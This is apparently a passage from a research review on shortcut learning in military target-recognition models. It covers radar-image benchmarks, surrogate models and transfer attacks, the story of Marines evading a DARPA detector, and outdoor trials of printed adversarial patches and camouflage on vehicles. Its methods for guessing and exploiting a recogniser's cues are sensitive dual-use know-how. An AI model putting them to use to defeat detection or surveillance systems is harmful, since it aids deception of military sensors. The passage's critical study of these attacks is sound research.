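Studies agree less on whether clutter helps the networks on MSTAR's own test. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, kept only the central 40 × 40 pixels and then gradually restored the background. Accuracy fell as they did so, and they conclude that background cannot help recognition. Shaya found the reverse, with whole chips scoring slightly higher than the vehicle alone, and so did Heiligers and Huizing, at 97.6% against 97.2%. The claim that clutter cannot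 help is also hard to reconcile with networks that do well on clutter alone. The differences in accuracy are small and near the top of the scale, and the studies may disagree because their networks or training differed.

### A newer dataset with the same weakness

Liu and colleagues spent nearly two years building ATRNet-STAR to replace MSTAR, which they criticise for the link between its vehicles and their backgrounds. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to lorries, in a city, a factory site, woodland, a stony area and on bare soil. Using five different scenes might break that link.

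Shaya's results show that they did not. The square is 80 pixels in the ATRNet-STAR rows. In the MSTAR row, it is 96 pixels for the background and 64 pixels for the vehicle. The "mask map" column gives the score from the square's position alone.

| Test | Whole chip | Background alone | Vehicle alone | Mask map | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | not needed | 10% |
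| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 5.2% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 5.2% | 2.5% |

In the same scenes, the network identified 63.3% of the vehicles from their surroundings, about 25 times the rate expected from guessing. The position of the square explains very little of this. The 90.8% on whole chips is below the 96.0% that Liu and colleagues report for a ConvNeXt network, because Shaya used at most 800 chips of each vehicle for training. The same limit applied to every kind of input, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them.

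However, the network may have reached 63.3% by recognising individual patches of ground rather than by learning anything general about where vehicles stand. The official split randomly assigns 70% of the chips to the training set and the rest to the test set. In the stony area, the radar recorded each vehicle from 12 directions and at 4 downward angles. Each of these views produced 8 chips, one for each combination of two frequency bands and four polarisations (combinations of the direction in which the radio waves vibrate when sent and received). All eight should show the same patch of ground from the same side. Shaya trained on about 30% of all the chips, so roughly nine in ten test chips from this scene would have had at least one other chip of the same view in the training set.

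That would be a different kind of shortcut from "warships are grey", because warships are painted grey in many places, whereas a particular patch of stones appeared with a particular lorry only on the days of the recording. MSTAR may well have the same problem, because its training and test chips share their clutter.

### What happens in new scenes

Liu and colleagues also provide a harder test, in which networks train on the stony area and bare soil and are then tested on the city, factory and woodland. The networks they tried scored between 12.9% and 33.6%. Liu and colleagues suspected that the background was interfering, and Shaya measured this interference.

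This change of scene cut the accuracy of Shaya's network from 96.8% to 22.8%. A network given only the vehicle did better in the new scenes, at 30.8%, and its advantage held in the city, the factory and the woodland, so the background had become a handicap. The background alone gave 75.6% accuracy in the training scenes but only 6.9% in the new ones, barely more than the mask map.

The network with whole chips lost 74 points when the scene changed, and the network with the vehicle alone lost almost 64, so most of the fall must have causes other than the handicap. Buildings and trees can hide part of a vehicle from the radar, and echoes from nearby trees can overlap the vehicle's own, so the vehicle itself looks different.

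The masks were also fairly loose. A typical vehicle's bounding box measures 45 × 45 pixels, so more than two-thirds of the 80-pixel square labelled "vehicle alone" lay outside the box. Some harmful background must have remained, and a tighter mask might have recovered more than 8 points. The exact cause of the errors is also unclear from this result. The new ground may have resembled ground that the network associated with another vehicle, or the network may have performed badly around buildings and trees that were absent from its training images. The vehicle-only network avoided both problems because its vehicles always appeared against the same black background.

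### A network trained on radar images

ConvNeXt was trained on photographs before it was trained on radar images, so a network specialised for radar might not rely on the ground in the same way. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *SARATR-X*, trained a specialist network of the same name on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, by hiding parts of each image and adjusting the network until it could fill them in. The aim is for the network to learn the general character of radar images, so that it needs fewer labelled examples of each target.

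Shaya fine-tuned SARATR-X on the same chips. On whole chips it matched ConvNeXt, with both scoring 99.1% on MSTAR, and 91.3% against 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR. When given only the background, SARATR-X scored higher in every training run, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that filling in missing parts of an image teaches a network a lot about the texture of terrain, but did not test this.

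Shaya concludes that SARATR-X relies on the background more than ConvNeXt does, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that SARATR-X can extract more from the background when it has nothing else to use. The new scenes allow a rough check, because a network that relies more on the background should gain more when the background is removed. Removing it raised SARATR-X's score by 9.3 points, from 16.8% to 26.1%, compared with 8.0 points for ConvNeXt. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to settle the matter. Training on radar images did not eliminate reliance on the background, and the scores on whole chips showed no sign of a difference between the two networks.

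### A cue that no mask would reveal

Shaya's other experiments concern the depression angle, which is how steeply the radar looks down. With the amount of training data held fixed, accuracy averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Spreading the same number of chips over more angles did not help.

A decline of this sort need not involve a shortcut, since a vehicle looks different from above, but a further experiment did produce one. Shaya trained networks on 30 vehicle types at two angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and on the other 10 types at 15 degrees only, then tested them on those 10 at 60 degrees. The networks correctly identified only 9.0% of the chips, compared with 22.4% when no vehicle had training chips at 60 degrees. Each type had the same total number of training chips in both cases, so seeing the other vehicles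 from the steep angle made the networks worse at identifying these 10. They assigned 89.5% of the chips to one of the 30 types they had seen from that angle, where random guessing would have assigned 75%. The networks had apparently learned to treat the steep view itself as a sign that a vehicle was one of the 30.

An army building a library of enemy vehicles could easily end up in this position, with many images of common types from every angle and only a few of a rare one. A user would see good results at 60 degrees for most vehicles (68.6% for the 30 types) and have no warning about the rest. Blanking out the background would not have revealed the problem either, because the steep angle affects the whole image, including the vehicle. Masking can only be used to check a cue that the tester has thought of and that occupies its own part of the image.

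### Other sensors

Comparable tests on optical and infrared images of military targets are hard to find. *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) calls the effect of shortcut learning in detecting tiny moving objects in infrared video "largely unexplored". Shaya mentions unpublished work on satellite radar images of ships, where a ship's location and size explain much of what the models learn.

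The radar percentages can't be assumed to hold for drone video. Colour video contains paint, shape and movement, any of which might be easier to learn than the ground, but it also contains more things that could become shortcuts. The civilian examples in the opening section give good reason to suspect that optical recognisers use such cues, but they don't measure how strongly a tank recogniser depends on mud or grass.

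### Parking as a countermeasure

An army chooses where to park its vehicles, so it can often change the ground they are seen against. If it believed that an enemy's recogniser had learned from vehicles on open grass, it could move its tanks onto gravel or up against buildings, without needing to know which patch of grass went with which vehicle. Moving them would use some fuel and would change what the last section called the share of targets that carry the cue.

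It is less certain how much an opponent would gain by moving its vehicles to new ground. Accuracy falls sharply in new scenes, but mostly because of clutter and obstruction, which would make a vehicle harder to recognise even for a model with no shortcuts. Soldiers already get some of this benefit by parking under trees. The additional loss of accuracy from exploiting the background cue may be closer to the 8 points that Shaya recovered by removing it, although Geng's 40-point fall on MSTAR suggests that it could be much larger where training covered only one kind of ground. An army that has to hold a particular road or ridge also cannot always choose its ground.

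It would be much harder to control which mistake the recogniser makes. Both benchmarks test identification, where an error means mistaking one vehicle for another. Passing off a tank as a lorry would be very useful to its owner, but the tank would have to stand on ground like that under the lorries in the training images. MSTAR is public, so anyone can look up what that ground was like. A fielded system's training images would presumably be secret, and if the network had memorised individual patches of ground, an opponent could hardly reproduce them even with the images.

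Decoys made of nothing but ground are even less promising. The network in these tests could name a vehicle from a frame of empty grass, but every chip came from an image with a vehicle in it, and the network had no output for "nothing here". Working systems usually search before they identify. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard design from 1993 that first picks out regions that may contain a target, then discards those that are only natural clutter, and then names the target. Empty grass would probably be discarded before the last stage, though suitable grass around a dummy vehicle might help the dummy pass for the right type.

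The same design limits the damage from moving a real tank, since a system can misidentify a vehicle and still report that something is there. Liu and colleagues did test detectors, which have to find the vehicle as well as name it. The detectors' average precision, which falls with both misses and false alarms, was between 83.5% and 95.5% in familiar scenes and between 20.4% and 37.2% in new ones. But this score falls both when a detector misnames a vehicle and when it overlooks one, and the difference would matter a great deal to a battery commander who fires at anything military.

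None of these experiments involved an attempt to deceive a network, and none tested a fielded one. A military recogniser's developers may have trained it on vehicles on many kinds of ground, which would weaken the link between a vehicle and its surroundings. Or they may have trained it on captured vehicles photographed at one test range over a week, in which case its training data would be a lot like MSTAR.

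## Experiments on guessing a model's cues without access to it

An army facing a real target recogniser will usually have neither the model nor its training images, so it has to guess which cue the model relies on. The chance that it guesses right and removes the cue (k in the theory section) would be very hard to measure for a fielded system, but experiments on other models give some idea of which guesses are likely to succeed.

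### Ways to learn a cue

The easiest way to guess a model's cues is to work out what its training images must have shown. An army knows how it paints its vehicles, and it often knows which of them foreigners have photographed at parades, on exercises or after capture. If every picture of a new tank shows it in green paint on a parade ground, green paint and tarmac are both reasonable guesses. But the army can't tell from the pictures which of the two the model relies on, or whether its developers noticed the problem and added other images.

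An opponent can also train a surrogate model on similar images and look for changes to the images that cause errors. The same changes may cause errors in the real model, an effect researchers call transfer.

An opponent would do better still with the real model. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 study for the Dutch research organisation TNO, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf list several ways to get it, including an insider at a partner organisation, cyber theft and reverse engineering of captured hardware. They think an opponent would rarely succeed, because military systems have several layers of security. However, a captured drone that still works could be useful even if its captors can't extract the model's weights, since they could show it pictures and see its output.

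Finally, an army can watch which of its vehicles and decoys the enemy attacks and which it ignores. This requires no technical skill, but the results are hard to interpret.

### RAND's test of how much knowledge helps

In 2022, the American research organisation RAND published *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, in which Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested how much less effective attacks become when the attacker knows less about the model. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of about 60,000 tiny colour images of ten kinds of object, such as cars, ships and dogs. The network classified 73% of unaltered images correctly. The researchers then attacked it with computed patterns at five levels of knowledge. An attacker with full knowledge could compute the patterns on the network itself, but at the other four levels the attacker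 had to use a surrogate model.

| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 65 points | 8% |
| Training data and design | 63 points | 10% |
| Training data only | 57 points | 16% |
| Design only | 58 points | 15% |
| Neither | 55 points | 18% |

Even the attacker who knew neither the data nor the design reduced the network's accuracy to 18%, when guessing would give 10%. Keeping everything secret therefore preserved only 10 points of accuracy. The researchers also blurred the attacker's training images to imitate an opponent whose camera or resolution differs from the owner's, which made the attack only 2 points less effective.

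Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to prioritize protecting its models' weights and training data. Their own figures support this advice only weakly, and they concede in a note that revealing such details gave the attacker a minor advantage. Knowing only the training data helped the attacker about as much as knowing only the model's design, and the one-point difference is too small to mean anything.

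The experiment also made the attacker's task easy. The images were only 32 pixels square, and the attacker could digitally alter every pixel, which an army can't do. RAND's own outdoor trials with printed patterns were much less successful. The attacker also lacked little information about the model. In the test with the right data and the wrong design, the surrogate was a smaller network of the same general kind. The report gives the owner's network 64 hidden layers in the main text but three layers in a note, so it's unclear how much the two designs differed. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the attacker who knew neither the data nor the design may have done so well because CIFAR-10 images are very alike, which would have made the surrogate nearly a copy of the real model.

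A toy test like this can show that hiding a model's weights doesn't make it safe from patterns computed elsewhere, but not how often an army would succeed against a tank recogniser. Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating the test on models in actual use. It also gives little evidence about whether an opponent could identify a shortcut that people can name, because the attacker never had to understand why the patterns worked. For that task, the training data probably matter more than RAND's figures suggest. Someone who has the images can see that every tank stands on grass, which can't be learned from the number of layers alone.

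### Transfer between sensors

Blurring only mildly imitates a change of sensor. Van Lier and colleagues tested a real change, using videos of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, filmed from 1,000 metres or more. They trained three separate detectors, one each for visible light, daytime infrared and night-time infrared. For each detector, they computed one faint pattern from videos of two vehicles, then laid it over every frame showing the other seven.

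The pattern made for daytime infrared cut the detector's average precision by 97% on daytime infrared. In an earlier test with the same sensor and time of day, random noise of the same strength had made almost no difference, so the pattern must have exploited something specific to the detector. But the pattern cut average precision by only 39% on nighttime infrared and 29% in visible light. The pattern made for visible light cut average precision on infrared by only 7% by day and 2% at night.

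These were digital overlays too, and the researchers knew everything about the detector they designed each pattern for. The results nevertheless suggest that an opponent's surrogate needs images from the same kind of sensor as the real model uses, and perhaps from the same time of day. Many nameable cues must also depend on the sensor, since a recogniser that uses only thermal images can't have learned that warships are grey.

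### Why separately trained models share shortcuts

Transfer depends on separately trained models making the same mistakes. Similar training images make this more likely, but they usually contain several cues that predict the label, and an opponent needs to know which one the model learned. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) tested whether different networks learn the same cue when all the available cues predict the label equally well.

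In one experiment, researchers trained networks on images of simple shapes on a black background, divided into three classes. Colour, shape, size and orientation each predicted the class perfectly, so a network could classify every training image correctly by using any one of them. The researchers then tested the networks on images that mixed the cues, such as the first class's shape in the second class's colour. If a network put this image in the second class, it was relying on colour.

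The researchers trained three very different designs, a plain feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, ten times each from different random starting weights. All three relied mainly on colour. In the feed-forward network and the transformer, colour determined almost every answer, and the answers matched the other cues only 33% of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers stopped colour from predicting the class, size became the cue the models relied on most. An opponent who found this out on a surrogate could therefore have predicted both the main cue used by the other designs and the cue that would replace it.

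The results were less clear-cut on photographs of faces, where ethnicity, gender and age all predicted the label. The networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age, whatever their design. But these cues together didn't fully explain the networks' perfect scores on test images where all the cues agreed. Scimeca and colleagues suspect that the networks had also learned an unlabelled cue. An opponent who considers only the cues that come to mind could miss such a cue.

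Scimeca and colleagues attribute the shared preference to the simplicity of the cues. A simple cue takes less information to describe, and many more settings of a network's weights implement a rule based on it, so training is more likely to end at one of them. This explanation may need some revision, because later work described in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that networks favour functions of a particular complexity, not necessarily the simplest ones. Geirhos and colleagues compare the problem to speech, where the effort a word takes depends on the speaker's anatomy and previous languages as well as on its length. What is easy for a network to learn may likewise depend on its design and earlier training.

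A network may even prefer the worse of two cues. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguish a cue's predictivity, meaning how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, meaning how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, every image contained a circle and a square, and the colour of each indicated the class. The square was the more reliable guide, at 90%. To measure overreliance on the circle, the researchers used

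bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best possible classifier

Reliance here means how closely the model's answers follow the circle minus how closely they follow the square. When the circle was larger than the square, a standard image network showed a positive bias toward the circle, even though the circle was right less often than the square. In related experiments without images, adding layers to a network increased the bias, while linear models showed very little.

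Hermann and colleagues suggest that this is why models often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of an image than the object does. The grass in an MSTAR chip would fit that description. Based on their work and that of Scimeca and colleagues, an opponent could sensibly start by guessing large areas and plain colours, and leave small details, such as the shape of a gun barrel, until later.

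The studies behind this advice used circles, squares and faces, and none tested it on vehicles. The advice also helps only if the cue was predictive in the training data. Ground is less likely to be a predictive cue if the vehicles in that data stood on many kinds of it.

Some evidence about newer and larger models comes from language models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compares 130 of them on multiple-choice questions and finds that their mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Each model was compared only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, so a company training one of its models on another can't explain the result. But language models are very different from tank recognisers, whose developers may each have a small collection of images that nobody else has seen.

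### Finding candidate shortcuts in a surrogate

Rosenzweig and colleagues used a surrogate model to discover that the street-scene network treated rubbish bins as evidence of a car, without looking inside the network itself. They trained the surrogate on the same images and chose a design called a BagNet because people can inspect how it reaches a decision. A BagNet scores small overlapping patches of an image separately (17 pixels square in this experiment) and averages the scores to decide whether the image contains a car. The researchers could therefore see exactly how much each patch contributed, which is much harder with an ordinary network because it combines information from distant parts of the image.

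The researchers kept the patches whose scores for "car" were in the top 1%, and used pixel-level labels to discard any that contained part of a car. The remaining patches were candidate shortcuts. Many showed plants, buildings or rubbish at the side of the road. The researchers then copied each candidate to other places in its own image and checked whether the closed model's answer changed. They tried 198 positions for each patch, including the original.

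This doubled the closed model's false alarms on the test images, from 10% to 20%. The surrogate's false alarms rose from 37% to 65%, so only part of the effect transferred. On average, a candidate patch made the closed model wrongly report a car in 20.6 of the 198 positions, compared with 11.9 for a random patch with no car in it. Pasting a patch into an image creates artificial edges, which alone might have caused the errors. To check, the researchers scrambled the pixels inside each candidate or replaced them all with their average colour. The number of positions with a false report fell to between 5 and 8, so most of the effect came from what the patches showed.

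The surrogate clearly helped, but its candidates still failed in about 90% of positions. Many of these positions were poor, since patches had almost no effect above street level and the most effect at the lower left, where oncoming cars usually appear. An opponent who put a false cue where real targets normally stand should do better than average. The patches made almost no difference to images that contained a car, so the experiment is more relevant to decoys than to camouflage.

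Rosenzweig and colleagues designed the method for people who check the safety of models, and it assumes access that an enemy would rarely have. The surrogate was trained on the same images as the closed model, and the researchers could query the closed model as often as they liked. An enemy with a working captured drone could query its model but would not have the training images. RAND's least informed attacker managed without the training images or queries, but had images from a very similar collection and could alter every pixel. Neither experiment shows how well an army would do with a surrogate trained on its own photographs and no way to query the real model.

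### The Marines and the cardboard box

People have apparently evaded a detector without a surrogate. Paul Scharre tells the story in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* repeats it, with comments from Scharre. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing a system to warn a squad when people approached. US Marines spent six days walking around in front of it to provide training data. A game followed in which any Marine who touched the robot without being detected would win. The robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider.

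All eight Marines won. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The press accounts agree on the main points, though WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023) gives the distance as 300 yards. Their agreement is weak evidence because they all retell Scharre's book. Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, a DARPA official, so the details depend on one man's memory.

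An anecdote like this is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but weaker evidence of how often. The eight attempts weren't independent, because four of the Marines worked in pairs and all eight faced the same detector in the same place. If they had been independent, they would imply with 95% confidence that more than two-thirds of similar attempts would succeed, since 0.69⁸ is about 5%. Task & Purpose also doesn't report how often the detector missed Marines who walked up to it normally that day. If it missed most of them, the box was unnecessary. People also tend to retell experiments with funny results, and a test in which the detector caught all eight Marines would probably not have made it into a book.

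The story doesn't show that the detector had learned a shortcut either. Its training data contained people walking, and a somersaulting Marine or a moving box looked like nothing in that data, which the opening section calls a diversity shift. Scharre interprets it similarly. He also told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023. Root pointed out that a tank still looks like a tank when it moves, whereas people change shape. A tank crew has fewer ways to make its vehicle look unfamiliar and still drive it.

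The Marines had the advantage of being the subjects of the training data, so they knew what it contained and could guess what it left out. An army whose vehicles appear in an enemy's training images may be able to reason the same way without knowing anything about neural networks.

### The lack of feedback

The Marines found out at once whether their ideas had worked, and Rosenzweig and colleagues got 198 answers for each patch. An army in the field rarely gets such clear answers. If the enemy doesn't attack a repainted tank, the model may have missed it, an analyst may have rejected the report, or the enemy may have had no weapon free.

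An invented example shows how slowly an army might learn from watching which of its vehicles are attacked. Suppose the enemy's model misses 1% of vehicles in their usual paint and 70% of repainted ones, and each day the enemy attacks a tenth of the vehicles the model reports. The daily chance of attack is then 9.9% for an ordinary vehicle and 3% for a repainted one. If the army watches 20 of each for a day, there is about a 29% chance that the repainted group will suffer at least as many attacks as the other. To have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference, the army would need about 200 vehicle-days of each kind. This assumes that the two groups differ only in paint and that attacks are independent, neither of which is likely in a war.

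The model may have changed by then. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the owner could develop a fix within days or weeks of noticing a deception and distribute a software update within hours. Noticing might take much longer, since successful camouflage gives the owner no report to examine. Retraining may not remove the shortcut if the new training images contain the same cue.

An army doesn't need feedback if it can easily use paint, covers and a different parking place together, because it doesn't have to know which one worked. It does need feedback when it can make only one change, or when the change makes its vehicles easier for human observers to see.

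Decoys give an opponent clearer feedback than camouflage does. If a missile hits a crude dummy that no careful analyst would mistake for a tank, the opponent has good reason to think that its guess about the model was right. However, the model's owner also learns from the strike, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the owner can immediately retrain the model on these false alarms.

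## Physical trials of hiding a target with patches, paint and altered signatures

The attacker in RAND's knowledge experiment could alter every pixel of the image that reached the model, but an army can alter only its own vehicles and the ground around them. It also doesn't choose the height or angle from which the enemy photographs them. Several research groups have tried to make computed patterns work under these conditions, usually by printing a patch and laying it on or beside a car. A patch may also work simply because it covers part of the car, so each result needs a comparison with a patch whose pattern wasn't computed.

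### Computing a patch, and what weakens it

A program computes a patch by the same repeated small adjustments as any other deceptive pattern, but it changes only the pixels inside the patch. A pattern fitted to one photograph would probably fail on the next, so the program pastes the patch into many photographs and can also vary its size, angle and brightness as it goes. Let s be the detector's confidence that a car is present, x a photograph and t a random change in viewing conditions. The program looks for the pattern P that minimises

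E[ s(x with t(P) pasted in) ]

which is the average confidence over all the photographs and conditions.

The pattern with the lowest average may be far from the best for any particular view. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured this gap in a simulated city, using a model that outlines each vehicle instead of drawing a box around it. Computing a separate printable patch for each of 24 views made the model fail on all 24, while a single printable patch computed for many vehicles at once made it fail on 42% of them.

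Printing alters the pattern further, since a printer can't reproduce every colour that a program can specify. Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, and the printed colours were on average 46% less vivid. However, this colour loss may not be the main obstacle. Patches computed using only colours that their printer could produce did better against some models than patches computed from a generic set of colours, and worse against others.

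Distance probably weakens a patch's effect more than viewing angle, lighting or dust. Each pixel of a photograph averages the light from a small area of the scene, and that area grows with distance. If it is 30 cm across, a patch 1.2 metres wide fills only about four pixels in each direction, and any finer pattern disappears. A flat patch on a roof also looks half as long from 60 degrees off the vertical as it does from directly above. Glare, shade and dust change its colours.

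In the simulated city, the printable patch made the outlining model fail 29% of the time when the camera was within 10 degrees of vertical, and never beyond 60 degrees. From nearly overhead, the patch succeeded 69% of the time at heights of 19 to 30 metres, but 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The time of day made less difference, and the patch succeeded between 11% and 17% of the time.

### RAND's drone trial

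*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes RAND's attempt to fool aerial object detection with printed patches. A drone followed a jeep around a desert property in California, mostly at 400 feet (about 120 metres), and recorded 22 video sequences. The researchers fixed patches up to 4 feet square to the jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran four versions of a widely used detector on the footage. One was trained only on everyday photographs, and the other three were trained further on images from satellites, aircraft or a low-flying drone.

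The patches had worked well when the researchers pasted them into images digitally. On the detector trained with drone images, the larger computed patch cut average precision from 71% to 2%, while a random patch of the same size made no difference, so the pattern itself was responsible. But the patch hid few vehicles. Average recall, the share of real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 77% to 73%. Most of the drop in average precision came from false alarms in and around the patch.

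In outdoor tests, Hartnett and colleagues found no frame in which a patch worked as intended, regardless of its size or the paper it was printed on. The detector reported no false objects on the patch and still detected the jeep, though it sometimes misclassified the jeep as a truck or even a building.

To check for a mistake, Hartnett and colleagues photographed the printed patches close up with phones, and the detector then reported many objects that weren't there. Pasting a patch digitally into a picture of the desert also worked, so neither the printing nor the desert scenery was the problem. They suspect the change in size caused the failure. One patch, computed on satellite images, would have covered a square 48 metres across on the ground, about 40 times the width of the printed version. In a digital test, shrinking a patch or the image around it to 89.5% of its size removed the effect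 completely.

An opponent with more time might have done better. All but one of these patches came from a program that did not vary their size, although the method allows it. The researchers report that adding such variation did not help, but they did not explore it systematically. The program also searched for patches that caused any kind of error, including false alarms, which do little to hide a vehicle. The detector trained on satellite images, which produced the paper's example frames, had an average precision of only 5% on its own test images before any attack. Some of the assessment relied on looking at frames rather than counting errors.

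For these reasons, the trial is good evidence that a patch can work digitally and fail completely outdoors, but weaker evidence that every patch would. Hartnett and colleagues point out that a patch is worth computing only if it works better than a print of some other object or texture. They didn't test such a print because their own patches had no effect.

### Printed patches that worked

In 2020, den Hollander and colleagues computed patches to hide vehicles from an aerial detector. Shrestha and colleagues reported that those patches became less effective as the camera moved away. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), Du, Chen and colleagues described the same patches as purely digital. They printed their own patches and tried them outdoors.

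Du and colleagues filmed three cars (grey, white and blue), some from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres above a side street, and some from a drone 60 metres above a car park. For each car, they divided the detector's average confidence with the patch by its average confidence without it.

In the street, roof patches reduced confidence to between 20% and 34% of its original level, depending on the car, the light and whether the car was moving. In the car park, they reduced it to 21% for the blue car, 51% for the grey and 75% for the white. The blue car stood in shade and the other two in sun, so the difference may come from the light as much as from the car's colour.

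The detector misses a car only if its confidence falls below the detection threshold. Unpatched cars in Du and colleagues' example photographs have confidence scores of about 0.9, and a typical threshold is 0.5. A white car that starts at 0.9 and keeps 75% of its confidence ends at about 0.67, so the detector still reports it. The blue car would end at about 0.19 from the same starting point, although its actual starting confidence was somewhat lower.

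The trial did not include a random patch outdoors, so it can't separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering a roof. The digital tests allow a rough comparison. In images of the street, a random roof patch lowered confidence by an average of 29%. On the real street, the computed patches lowered it by 66% to 80%, so the pattern very likely mattered there. In images of the car park, a random patch lowered confidence by 51%. In the real car park, the computed patches lowered it by 25% on the white car, 49% on the grey car and 79% on the blue car, so only the blue car's result clearly exceeded the random patch's.

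Du and colleagues had several advantages over the RAND team. They had complete knowledge of the detector, and it worked well on cars at both sites before they added any patches. They had hundreds of photographs of each site, taken from the same height used in the test, and they designed their program to lower the detector's confidence directly. Their cameras were 40 to 60 metres away, compared with 120 for RAND. Their roof patch was slightly smaller than RAND's, so print size was not an advantage.

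An army might match some of these conditions at a fixed depot that it can photograph beforehand with its own drones. This would be much harder for moving vehicles, and harder still without access to the detector.

### New and borrowed results in Woo and Lee

*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports the same outdoor results as Du and colleagues, so the outdoor evidence is still one set of trials from 2021. The paper describes printed patches on grey, white and blue cars, filmed from 40 and 60 metres, and reports that roof patches worked best outdoors. All eleven of its outdoor measurements are identical to Du and colleagues', as are its totals of 5,225 video frames in the street and 2,126 in the car park, and the heading of its table cites them.

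Later researchers may count the same evidence twice. Shrestha and colleagues, for instance, cite Woo and Lee and the RAND trial as two independent studies that suggest a gap between digital and physical results.

In digital tests, Woo and Lee tried patches on the car's roof, strips around three sides and strips along two sides. They compared each arrangement with random patterns in the same positions. The detector's average precision was 56.2% without any patch.

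| Position | Precision, random pattern | Precision, computed pattern | Fall in confidence, random pattern | Fall in confidence, computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the roof | 20.0% | 6.0% | 29.1% | 72.6% |
| Around three sides | 27.3% | 7.5% | 20.7% | 85.5% |
| Along two sides | 39.7% | 10.9% | 15.7% | 67.4% |

The strips around three sides lowered confidence most, by 85.5%. Woo and Lee attribute the damage from computed patches mainly to the patterns rather than to the presence of a patch. This is true for confidence but not for average precision. A random patch on the roof lowered average precision by 36 points and the computed pattern lowered it by 50, so about 72% of the damage required no knowledge of the model. For the strips around three sides, the share was 59%.

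The evidence that roof patches work better than strips outdoors is much weaker than the evidence from the digital comparison, because it comes from only two parked cars on one sunny street. On the grey car, the roof patch reduced confidence to 25% of its original level and the strips reduced it to 43%. On the white car, the figures were 29% and 75%. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips did worse because they have to lie in exactly the right place relative to the car, whereas a roof patch moves with it. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it by moving the strips.

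Of these patch trials, the one with strips provides the strongest evidence of a shortcut. The strips leave the car uncovered, yet random strips along two sides cut average precision by about 17 points, so the detector's output depends on what surrounds the car. Woo and Lee mention road texture, shadows and the contrast between the car and its background as possible cues. But a car with bright strips beside it also looks unlike anything in an ordinary training set, and the experiment doesn't show whether precision fell because the strips removed a familiar cue or because they added an unfamiliar object. Replacing the road beside the car with a different but ordinary surface would be a better test.

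### Comparing computed decals with plain ones

Shrestha and colleagues compared every computed decal with an ordinary printed design of the same size. They tested eleven models in the simulated city. For each model, they counted only the vehicles it had found before they added a decal.

The computed patterns had almost no effect on the four detectors. The detectors lost 2.9% to 6.8% of the vehicles with a computed decal, but they also lost 1.1% to 4.9% of those with the ordinary design. The largest difference between the two designs for any detector was 2.6 percentage points. The ordinary design alone accounted for between about a third and nine-tenths of the computed decals' apparent success, depending on the detector and the colours.

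Models that outline vehicles varied much more. A computed decal hid 77% of vehicles from one of them and the ordinary design hid 17%, while each hid less than 2% from another. The computed decal's advantage also depends on which ordinary object it is compared with. Against the outlining model that the researchers studied most closely, the computed decal succeeded 12.7% of the time and the ordinary design 0.1%. A plain grey square of the same size succeeded 8.2% of the time, about two-thirds as often as the computed decal.

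Covering a roof can also make a vehicle easier to find. The same model often missed much of a box truck's large, featureless body. Adding a grey square to the roof improved the model's outline of the truck in 96% of views, and the ordinary design improved it in 98%. An army that covered its vehicles without testing the result might help the enemy find them.

The physical part of the study used two die-cast model vehicles, photographed from distances scaled to represent a drone's height. It compared 24 pairs of photographs, each pair showing a vehicle with and without a printed decal. In the 21 pairs that represented heights within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle in every photograph. One decal succeeded at a closer distance, outside that range.

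Shrestha and colleagues report no successes in 21 physical trials and put the true success rate at no more than 13.3%, with 95% confidence. They correctly conclude that the trials can't rule out the 12.1% rate found in simulation. If that were the true rate, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing no successes.

The limit is probably too low, because the 21 photographs came from only seven camera positions and several were near repeats. Counting each position as one trial would raise the limit to about 35%, so the test can't distinguish a decal that does nothing from one that works a third of the time. The test took place indoors and on a driveway, and Shrestha and colleagues make no claim about full-size vehicles outdoors.

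### Computed camouflage in military colours

A bright printed patch may hide a vehicle from a model but draw people's attention. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer IOSB institute looked for patterns that would resemble ordinary military camouflage. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), they let a program choose only the arrangement of existing camouflage colours. The targets were computer-generated people wearing clothes covered in the resulting pattern.

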